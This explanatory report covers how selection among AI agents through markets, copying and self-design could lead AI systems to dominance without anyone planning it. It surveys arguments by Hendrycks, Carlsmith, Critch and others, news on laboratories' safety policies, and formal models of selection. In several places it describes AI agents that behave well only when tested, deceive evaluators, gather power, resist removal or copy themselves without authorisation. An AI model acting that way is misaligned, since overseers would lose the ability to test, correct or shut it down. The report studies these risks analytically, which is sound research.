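# Selection among AI agents as a route to harmful dominance without planning

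## What is the argument, and how does it differ from the usual case about power-seeking AI?

An AI system may become common and come to control a great deal simply because it tends to spread and gather resources. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the system has no intentions of its own. If one version of an AI agent wins more customers than its rivals, keeps more computing power, or leaves more working copies, it will make up a growing share of the agents in use, and its other behaviors will become more common too. Biologists call this process selection. A selection pressure is any feature of an environment that makes some variants persist or multiply more than others, and a variant's fitness is the expected number of copies or successors it leaves in a given environment.

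Some researchers think the process could end in dominance, a state in which AI systems hold enough resources or essential roles that people can no longer remove or correct them. The best-known modern version of the argument, Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), rests on competition among companies and armies. Hendrycks calls the favoured systems "selfish", but only to describe how they behave. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes much of Hendrycks's case but accepts that evolved deception needs no conscious intention. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), he gives the example of a moth that is unaware of the mimicry on its wings.

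### The case that starts from planning

Most worry about AI and power starts somewhere else, with a system that works out for itself that power would be useful. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave this case its standard form. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
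2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in all).
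5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six coming true at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

In the opening premise, a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense, but a thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that merely writes a business plan on request. Strategic awareness means that the models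 used in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. AlphaGo lacks this awareness because it models only the game. A strategically aware system could predict roughly as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

The step from capability to danger depends on these conditions. Power is useful for a wide range of objectives, so a system that plans and understands what power does has a reason to acquire some, whatever its ultimate goal. A system that lacks either the planning or the understanding does not have this reason.

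Carlsmith considers things that spread without planning. He contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to stay. In a footnote, he acknowledges that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (imaginary self-copying nanomachines) are a closer analogy, but he sets them aside because they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. The selection argument is about AI agents that spread as these things do but are much more intelligent.

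Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect less trouble from systems that do not seek power. They can do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and they will not fight to keep that power when people step in, so it is hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. Selection might be one reason. If people keep removing the systems that are easy to remove, those that are hard to remove will remain, even if none of them resists. It is much less clear how far this could go against alert human opponents, and Carlsmith's point remains largely convincing until someone can show the mechanism working at scale.

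The two arguments are compatible. Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents that plan, deceive and seek power, so on his account selection is often the source of power-seeking. The selection argument's distinctive and more surprising claim is that harmful dominance could arise even if no system has reasoned its way to seeking power.

### What natural selection requires

The argument builds on the work of the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation), the different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations (heredity). While these conditions hold, the population will evolve. In 1985, Lewontin called them both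 necessary and sufficient, a wording that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*.

Lewontin noted that his principles specify no mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. He also noted that they do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. Any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and Lewontin applied the principles at levels from molecules to whole ecosystems.

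One of his examples shows that selection can work without planning. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a tube with raw material and the enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which were copied faster under particular conditions. When the tube contained a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Over 41 minutes, with enough raw material, one ordinary molecule would leave about a thousand descendants and one resistant molecule about 1.5 million. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute. The resistance therefore helped only when the chemical was present, and it spread then even though RNA molecules have no model of the chemical or of anything else.

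The RNA is a replicator, a term for anything whose traits pass through copying largely intact, whether it copies itself or something else copies it. A trait can also spread without being useful if it is linked to another trait that is under selection. These correlated traits make the results of selection harder to foresee, since a buyer who rewards one quality may unknowingly spread another.

Reproduction may not be strictly necessary for natural selection. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) offers simulations as a proof of concept that a population can evolve even if its members never reproduce. This matters for AI because a system could also become more prevalent without being copied, by staying in service while others go out of use.

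### What there is to copy in an AI system

A language model is a program that continues text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a large file of numbers that training produces. Even Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in general use, has about 600 million of them. A model becomes a language-model agent when developers place it in software that turns its text into actions. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats over many steps.

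Much of what makes one agent different from another therefore lies outside the weights. A system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before starting work, may be a paragraph long. Other small files can hold the agent's notes from earlier tasks or the code that connects it to its tools. Two agents can share the same weights and behave quite differently. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to agents that differed only in their system prompts. Anyone can copy or edit a text file in a moment, while the weights of a large model take up a lot of storage and need specialised hardware to run. An agent whose model runs on a company's servers could copy its text files to a new machine and keep using the same weights over the internet for as long as the company allowed it.

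For this reason, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for risk assessments to cover both the model and the whole agent system around it.

Variation is easy to find, since developers train many different models, and users and companies adapt them further with their own prompts and software. Heredity can work by direct copying, by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) or by imitation, as when one company reproduces the design of a rival's successful product. AI systems can also pass on traits they acquire while in use, which biological organisms mostly cannot do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute of one of the biologists in the current debate, lists this among the differences that could make AI evolution fast. Differential success may mean sales, hours of use or survival on a computer that nobody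 is checking.

An exact copy of a weight file introduces no variation, however, and Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a model which reproduces only in this way replicates but cannot evolve. Selection could still favor some existing models over others, as it does with Lewontin's two strains of bacteria, but nothing new would appear until someone or something altered a copy. Hintze describes several ways this could happen. A model might fine-tune a copy of its weights on a collection of text that it inherits and varies, which would take one fine-tuning run per generation. Or it might train a child model on its own output, which takes billions of words or word fragments and days of computing. Changing a prompt takes far less computing than either, since a language model can rewrite a paragraph of instructions in seconds, so if AI agents do evolve, the text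 files are a likely place for evolution to start.

### Who copies, and who decides

AI agents can be copied by two routes. On the market route, a firm builds its next product from the version that sold, and users adopt whatever seems to be working for other people. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models a small case of this, in which 512 users each choose a model and a general instruction for their AI assistant, and the less successful users tend to imitate the more successful. None of these users is trying to breed agents. On the self-copying route, called self-replication, an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without human help.

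Selection is human-directed when people decide which systems to copy or keep, as dog breeders decide which animals have puppies. It is undirected when no one decides and the systems that remain are those that survived in an open environment.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe this contrast as one between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in *Evolvable AI* (2026), while Boudry uses "domesticated" and "feral" in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). The contrast does not match the two routes exactly. A company could direct self-copying, for example, by letting an agent copy itself a thousand times and keeping only the copies that pass a safety test. The market is harder to classify because a person or firm is behind every purchase, yet no one chooses the overall mix of AI systems in an economy. Boudry counts designers, consumers and regulators as breeders and expects them to select for friendliness.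 Hendrycks thinks competition leaves them too little room to choose, and much of the disagreement about the market route is over whether he is right about this.

### From Butler to the present debate

The idea dates back to June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler wrote that usefulness to people had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals. He predicted that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world without having any ambition, because more people every day were spending their lives tending them. Butler was describing the market route, and he saw that it was limited because machines would depend on people to reproduce until they developed reproductive organs of their own. He proposed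 destroying every machine at once, and added that if this proved impossible, it would show that people were already in servitude, a condition close to what this report means by dominance.

Later researchers supplied parts of the argument that Butler lacked. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce by using a description of itself twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as something to copy into it. By the early 1990s, researchers in artificial life had self-replicating programs that evolved by natural selection inside a computer. Economists had been treating market competition as a form of evolution since Armen Alchian's work of 1950.

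Hendrycks applied these ideas to modern AI in 2023. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied in a journal article, also titled *The Selfish Machine*, that human breeding of AI differs from evolution in the wild, though they agreed that superintelligent systems reproducing without supervision could pose a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry renewed the warning in 2026, and Boudry replied that today's systems remain thoroughly domesticated. Their *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. The three concede that this copying did not come from evolution, but say it offers a route to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry still thinks they overstate how near the danger is, but he endorses their proposal to ban releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

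## Why might competition among firms favour AI systems that gather power?

Hendrycks expects commercial and military rivalry to reward AI agents that serve themselves at people's expense. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential success.
2. Competition makes selection strong, perhaps strong enough to outweigh what developers do for safety.
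3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits over altruistic ones.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

He treats premise 1 as nearly certain and the strength of selection as a matter of degree. He argues that selection will be intense if agents adapt quickly, if there are many varied agents, or if competition is fierce. He uses a deliberately optimistic story to show what it would take for premise 2 to fail. A rich laboratory called OpenMind finds the recipe for human-level AI, its staff are incorruptible, and it sells the system cheaply enough that few others bother to build their own. In that world, the researchers' intentions shape nearly every AI agent. The market of 2026 is very different, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all selling agent platforms to the same companies.

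### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its conduct helps its own information to spread, often to others' detriment. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but selfish in this sense because it protects its sisters and its queen, which share much of its genetic information. An AI agent that helped its near-copies and neglected people would count as selfish for the same reason.

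The label "selfish" covers much conduct without ill intent. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish even if it has no concept of human beings. So does a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, because the family may be outraged if someone proposes to delete it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later paper he co-wrote, gives the example of AI that helps engineers build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand.

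Such a broad definition of selfishness makes premise 3 easier to accept and the conclusion less alarming. For example, spreadsheet software would count as selfish towards bookkeepers. Yet Hendrycks restates his conclusion as a prediction that influential AI agents will have no motivation to cooperate with people, which does not follow from a definition that leaves out motives.

The danger has to come from narrower traits, such as deceiving people, gathering resources or being hard to remove, and each needs its own explanation. He partly concedes this in an appendix, noting that seeking power can lower fitness. An agent that hoards resources may lose to one that uses them to produce offspring, and an agent may do best by sacrificing itself for its relatives.

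### How firms hand over authority

The paper's main illustration is a fictional story in which ordinary companies start by using AI agents for tasks such as emails and advertising, and people check the results. The checks rarely find errors, so after some months or years a company drops them to save time. It also gives looser instructions. After an agent has written good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year, the company simply tells it to devise the next campaign. Open-ended work needs wider powers, so the company gives the agent access to a bank account, control over other agents and, in time, the power to hire and dismiss staff. A rival that keeps people in charge has higher costs and works more slowly, so it must either hand over similar powers or lose business.

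Nobody in the story intends to put AI in charge. The same logic applies in war, where the stakes are higher. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, and a 100 percent chance of losing the war if the enemy uses them and they don't. Commanders who believe they are fighting for survival may well accept the 10 percent risk.

Competition could change both how much AI systems decide and what kind of agents make the decisions. More delegation brings a society closer to AI dominance even if every agent is honest, because people come to depend on systems they no longer supervise. Hendrycks also expects the agents to behave worse. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can and can also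 break the law, so it will do better whenever a profitable offence goes unnoticed.

How much a company gains from an agent that is willing to break the law depends on enforcement. If detection is likely and penalties are heavy, the company has good reason to pay extra for an agent that stays within the law. The argument that companies will delegate more work to AI is stronger, because it assumes only that AI does the work more cheaply or better.

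In the final stage of the story, AI systems design their own successors. A generation might then last minutes, and the designs least bound by their original programming would change fastest. Humans lose most of their influence over what AI systems are like in this stage, which requires capabilities well beyond those in the earlier stages.

### Deception, power and weaker safeguards

Hendrycks attributes deception partly to the way people judge AI. Developers reward a model for answers that human raters believe are right, so when the raters are mistaken, training favours the answer they believe over the true one. An agent that only looks useful to its owner can spread for the same reason.

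Safety tests can favour AI agents that conceal bad behaviour, as Volkswagen did when it installed software that made its cars run cleanly during official emissions tests and pollute more on the road. If a few agents in a large population happen to behave well only when tested, testing will remove the other badly behaved agents and leave those few, so concealment will become more common. For this argument, Hendrycks draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect punishment.

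Some kinds of deception take more thought than others. In lecture slides on the argument, Hendrycks distinguishes camouflage, which is fixed, from the behaviour of a mockingbird that has learned by trial and error to feign injury near its nest. A chimpanzee that misleads others about where food is hidden must have some idea of what they believe. Selection can favour all three, but only the chimpanzee's deception comes close to the strategic awareness in Carlsmith's argument. An AI agent that behaved differently when tested could resemble either the mockingbird or the chimpanzee, and its behaviour alone might not show which.

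Owners who choose AI agents for their performance can also end up favouring agents that gather power. An agent with more money, computing capacity or influence often does its owner's work better, and owners keep and copy agents that work well. Owners also hesitate to switch off a system that their daily operations rely on, however it became part of them. An agent doesn't have to value power for this to happen, though Hendrycks expects agents that do value it to do better still.

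His evidence that competition weakens safety comes from the history of AI research, in which researchers repeatedly gave up some understanding of their systems in return for better performance. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching more than 200 million moves a second, following explicit rules that its engineers could read. The later program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, played against itself and was beating typical human players within two hours, but nobody could tell why it chose a particular move. Large language models went further, developing abilities that their makers had neither planned nor foreseen.

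This history shows selection for performance while transparency declined. It is weaker evidence about competition between careful and careless firms, because the whole field, including careful laboratories, moved to deep learning (training large networks of artificial neurons). Developers also now train language models to refuse dangerous requests, a safeguard that chess programs did not need.

### Why natural altruism might not protect people

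Evolution has produced plenty of cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that an evolved population of AI agents would be friendly, because the usual causes of cooperation depend on relationships that people and advanced AI may not have.

Reciprocity, or helping another in expectation of some return, lasts only while each party has something to offer. People seldom cooperate with ravens because ravens can do little for them, and people may have as little to offer a far more capable AI. Kin selection spreads altruism between relatives because relatives often share the genes that make an animal help them. Humans have more in common with cows than with any AI, so kinship among AI agents would lead them to favour one another rather than humans. Group selection rewards groups whose members cooperate, but a mixed group of people and AI agents would beat an all-AI group only if the people added something.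 Group selection can also make groups more hostile to outsiders, as it may have done in chimpanzees.

The argument that altruism would fail assumes that AI systems no longer need people. While people own the data centres, pay for the electricity and decide which agents to copy, pleasing them raises an agent's fitness, and Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity could hold for as long as people remain useful. Boudry also expects human choice to keep AI tame during this period. The failure of altruism therefore cannot explain how AI systems would become independent of people. That explanation has to come from the growing delegation in the story about companies.

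### Competition without a schemer

Almost twenty years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described where such competition might end. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) imagines a population of uploads, human minds running as software, that compete for work and can copy themselves. In one scenario, the uploads gain efficiency by replacing parts of their minds with standard components from outside suppliers, until nothing conscious is left and the economy continues without anyone to benefit from it. In another, they do nothing but work, because play, humour and art no longer help them compete. Neither scenario requires anyone to plan the outcome. Each upload makes these changes to stay competitive, and those that refuse become a smaller part of the population.

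Bostrom argues that a population can become steadily more productive and intelligent while losing everything that made its success worth having. Hendrycks describes a related process, fitness convergence, in which agents that can edit their own goals lose ground if they value anything besides spreading, so eventually only those that value spreading alone remain. His version requires agents that understand what they are pursuing, whereas Bostrom's outsourcing uploads could drift into the same outcome without anyone wanting it.

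Such drift can be slow. Bostrom (2009) pointed out that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could. Natural selection does not favour this, but it needs many generations to change such preferences. Selection might change AI agents sooner, since new versions can follow one another much faster than human generations.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), tells several versions of a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, in mining, construction, manufacturing and other industries, until they need nothing from outside. Their human staff retire on generous terms. Regulators struggle to follow what the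 companies are doing. They also find it hard to build a legal case, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers and consumers are getting cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies are working against their long-term interests, the facilities are well defended and supply basic needs. The companies go on using up land, water and oxygen until people cannot survive.

In a second version, engineering is automated before management, and the ending is the same. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competitive pressure has a similar effect in the production web because it keeps replacing slower producers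 with faster ones. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough, since another company would take over its role.

The slower versions of the story involve no secret plan to remove people, but they do involve planning, since their highly capable systems negotiate, plan production and defend their sites. In a faster version, automated organisations leak information to weaken companies' bargaining positions and hand out cars and yachts to discourage regulation, which is hard to distinguish from scheming.

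Competition explains why companies automate, but not why automated companies would stop serving their owners. This gap affects both Critch's story and Hendrycks's argument. A company whose AI managers stayed loyal could automate just as completely, trade just as fast and pay the proceeds to its shareholders. Competition would eliminate loyal systems only if loyalty, or the work needed to ensure it, put companies at a significant disadvantage.

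### Do firms with fewer checks gain ground?

Several AI companies have described caution as a competitive disadvantage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard argument that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Some of the harm from a bad release also falls on outsiders rather than on the developer.

Anthropic's change to its safety policy is the clearest case of a company yielding to competitive pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) said the revision would strengthen what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.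 But the company also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that blaming the decision on competitive pressure was an oversimplification but did not seem wrong. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". A company may have reasons to blame its rivals for an unpopular decision, but this is close to what premise 2 predicts.

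By contrast, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model early that August because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. On 18 August the company announced a pause in some of its work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quoted Altman as saying that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum.

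These decisions are evidence against a simple race in which every firm always goes as fast as it can, but the restraint had limits. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. Altman still expected to release new models soon. The leading companies also signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. This request suggests that the companies found it hard to slow down alone.

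Sales figures do not show the less careful firms pulling ahead. Anthropic has usually been more openly cautious than OpenAI, yet *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion in November 2026, against about $70 billion for OpenAI. Other measures favour OpenAI. In an August survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 162 businesses named their main platform for running agents, and 53 chose OpenAI's, 39 Google's and 18 Anthropic's. Company spending data reported on 24 August in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) also pointed to a shift towards OpenAI, but they came too soon after the pause to show any business lost because of it.

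None of these figures compares firms by how thoroughly they test their models, and price and quality also affect sales. The figures make it hard to argue that caution drives firms out of business, but they could easily fail to show a smaller disadvantage that adds up over many product generations.

Economic models suggest that the effect of competition depends on the kind of risk. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. More effective safety training data lowers a business's cost per unit of output, with diminishing returns. A business that has fewer accidents than its rivals has lower costs and takes sales from them, so competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier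 may invest too little, because the businesses keep part of the benefit of its safety work.

Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, such as toxic language or bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh that covers disasters that would hit every firm at once. In this model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and they race indefinitely when the shared risk is low but do not race when it is high. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities from each other. OpenAI's slowdown over the summer, after it saw worrying behaviour in its own models, fits this picture reasonably well.

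Competition may lead firms to improve the kinds of safety that customers notice and neglect the kinds they cannot see. A travel agency soon learns if its chatbot gives bad advice, but it cannot easily tell whether the agent that runs its bookings will be impossible to replace in five years. It also has little reason to pay for protection against that on everyone else's behalf. Whether such neglect would make power-gathering agents common depends on how large their advantage is and how faithfully their successors inherit it. Hendrycks, Bostrom and Critch do not quantify either in their arguments, and the economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who warn of AI catastrophe to produce a formal model.

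## What do mathematical models of selection predict?

Cowen made his complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and Cowen could not see how a verbal argument supported such a figure when evolutionary biology and economics both have many models.

He wanted a model to include two facts about people. First, at least early on, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Second, they can use what economists call principal-agent contracts, which tie a worker's reward to the result. These contracts would affect which agents spread, because people might stop investing in AI agents if the agents shirked altogether.

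Two theoretical papers from 2026 include human choice over which systems multiply. Neither models contracts, though one includes rewards that serve some of the same functions.

### How quickly an advantage spreads

The usual starting point is the replicator equation. Let x be a variant's share of the population, f its fitness, and φ the average fitness of the whole population. Then

dx/dt = x(f − φ)

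A variant's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. The share changes faster when the gap is wider and when the variant is already common enough to leave many copies. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) applies a version of the equation to farmers who trade with each other and differ in their social preferences. This version divides the right-hand side by the average fitness, which alters the pace of change but not its direction.

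Suppose a new variant makes up 1 percent of AI agents and leaves 5 percent more copies per generation than the others. The ratio of the variant to other agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. It reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.2 generations, so the variant passes half the population in generation 95. This takes about three months if a generation lasts a day, as it might for prompts that software rewrites overnight, and about 95 years if a generation lasts a year, as it might for agents that companies replace when annual contracts run out.

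The variant's early spread is easy to miss. It gains only 0.05 percentage points in the first generation, and after 47 generations, half the time it takes to reach 50 percent of agents, it still accounts for just 9 percent. Near 50 percent, it gains 1.2 points per generation.

The time a variant takes to spread depends more on the size of its advantage than on how rare it is at the start. With an advantage of 1 percent instead of 5, the same spread takes about 460 generations, and with 50 percent it takes 12. Starting from one agent in a million instead of one in a hundred only triples the time.

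Selection also depends on heredity. If more than about 4.8 percent of the variant's copies lose the useful trait each generation, the losses cancel a 5 percent advantage and the variant does not spread. A company that rewrites its agents from scratch every year could easily exceed that rate, while one that copies last year's prompt would not.

Learning can greatly shorten the time a population takes to adapt. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) simulates a population whose environment suddenly changes, when only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that now works best. With selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations to recover 99 percent of its lost growth. If individuals also learn, and pass on enough to close a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, recovery takes 22 generations. If they can also try out a modified version of themselves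 before learning, it takes 6.2. The settings are illustrative, but the reason for the difference is general: learning improves everyone at once, so the population doesn't have to wait for a rare type to multiply.

Whether selfish variants win depends on the variants' fitness, which the replicator equation takes as given and which can depend on which other variants are present. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) contrasts independent replication, which it calls selfish, with a hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each member benefits directly or indirectly from all the others. The same mathematics covers both, so Hendrycks's third premise, that selection tends to favour selfishness, is a claim about the fitness of particular AI agents and needs evidence about them. People also influence that fitness, since removing a variant reduces the number of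 copies it leaves.

### Traits that nobody rewards

Biologists predict how correlated traits change under selection with the multivariate breeder's equation:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation. The list β gives the strength of selection on each trait, meaning how much fitness changes with that trait while the others stay fixed. G is a table of how much the traits vary in ways that offspring inherit, and of how closely they vary together. For two traits, the equation becomes

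Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose that companies choose agents only on cost, but the agents also differ in how thoroughly they check their work. If both traits are measured in units that give each a heritable variance of 1, then G₁₁ and G₂₂ are both 1 and G₁₂ is the genetic correlation. Thorough agents tend to cost more, and the correlation is 0.8. If selection on cost is −0.5 and selection on checking is zero, cost falls by 0.5 in one generation and checking falls by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The agents become less careful even though no company wanted that, and this can happen without anyone noticing.

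In this example, companies would have to reward checking with a strength of 0.4 to keep it from declining. Cost would then fall by only 0.18, so companies would lose almost two-thirds of the saving they were seeking.

Pilgrim and colleagues found such a link in their simulated market, where the correlation between accuracy and the amount of text agents produced was 0.82. These links can also work in people's favour. If the agents that follow instructions most reliably are also the most honest, buyers who reward reliability will spread honesty without trying to.

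The equation works best over a few generations, while G stays roughly constant. This assumption is safer for animals than for software. An engineer who invents a cheap way to check an agent's work can weaken the link between cost and care in a single release, and an AI system that designs its own successor might do the same.

### When AI systems design their successors

Under the simplest reading of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. A population whose members differ in fitness therefore keeps improving, but only in the sense that its members leave more copies on average.

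The theorem depends on offspring resembling their parents. Once they differ, average fitness changes for two reasons: fitter parents leave more offspring, and offspring may be fitter or less fit than their parents. In biology the second effect is usually negative because most mutations do harm, and it can outweigh a large advantage. In an example where designs vary in two traits, one design has a high, narrow peak of fitness, about as wide as a typical mutation, and another has a peak half as high but ten times as wide. The narrow design settles at about 38 percent of its maximum growth because many of its offspring land off the peak. The broad design keeps 90 percent of its maximum, which is 45 percent of the narrow design's, so it grows faster, an effect biologists call survival of the flattest.

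*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with design. Each AI program proposes successors, which may have little in common with it. The possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, and a lineage never returns to a design it has left. Harris notes that the number of programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. People do not control which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing each program's descendants receive. This allocation is the program's fitness, so fitness depends by definition on human choice, the first thing Cowen asked for.

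Under these assumptions, average fitness need not rise. For example, it declines indefinitely in a single line of programs that each design one slightly worse successor. The lineage exponent, Harris's term for the average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies per generation, determines which lineage dominates in the long run. Suppose that program A triples in the first generation but its successors only replace themselves, while program B and all its successors double every generation. A leads 3 to 2 after one generation but trails 32 to 3 after five. Tests of a program's current performance can therefore be a poor guide to which lineage will dominate.

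Harris finds that steady improvement returns if fitness has a ceiling and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that makes only exact copies of itself from then on. Average fitness then climbs to the highest level that any reachable design approaches. When new designs turn out worse, locked copies of the old ones are still there to outgrow them. Without the ceiling, this improvement is not guaranteed, and very poor programs can keep reappearing as a sizeable fraction of the population.

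High fitness helps people only if fitter programs are also more useful to them. Harris supposes that programs of a given fitness have an average value to people, which varies smoothly with fitness and is bounded above and below. The population's expected value then settles at the average value of programs with maximum fitness. But if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, this result no longer holds, because a few bad programs can keep appearing even as their share of the population shrinks towards zero.

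Deception spreads when it earns a program computing resources. In the last part of his analysis, Harris treats fitness as the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from misleading human evaluators. The two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse at designing capable successors. With locked copies and a ceiling on fitness, the population ends up with both the highest capability it can reach and the deception that is rewarded most. Deception is rewarded directly in this model, even though no evaluator means to reward it.

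The result depends heavily on the two contributions being independent. If deceiving evaluators used up computing that could have gone into real work, a program could not maximise both, and selection might lead to little or no deception. The result also concerns the very long run. A lie that gains a program only 1 percent more computing would take hundreds of generations to spread, and people might catch it in the meantime.

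Harris tentatively advises allocating computing according to objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement. He accepts that programs could still learn to score well without doing the intended job, but selection would no longer favour fooling people in particular. Lo and Zhao show why a bad test is dangerous when systems can search for their own improvements. If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants leads a system to that behaviour faster, while its measured score keeps improving.

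### Why selection might favour some help for people

Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. In a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when this would be true. Their model contains families of AI systems, or lineages, each made up of many running instances. In every generation, an instance either uses all its resources to multiply or gives up a fraction c of them to benefit people. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour self-directed and the second aligned.

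Helpful behaviour can spread only if people favour the AI instances that helped them. Dependence alone is not enough. If helpful AI makes people richer and they spend the money on more AI of every kind, the selfish lineages grow as much as the helpful ones without giving up anything to help.

Lo and Zhao's main idea is that helping can work as insurance. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once, and they may then need people to restore them. If people prefer to restore instances that have been helpful, a lineage survives such failures better when some of its instances help.

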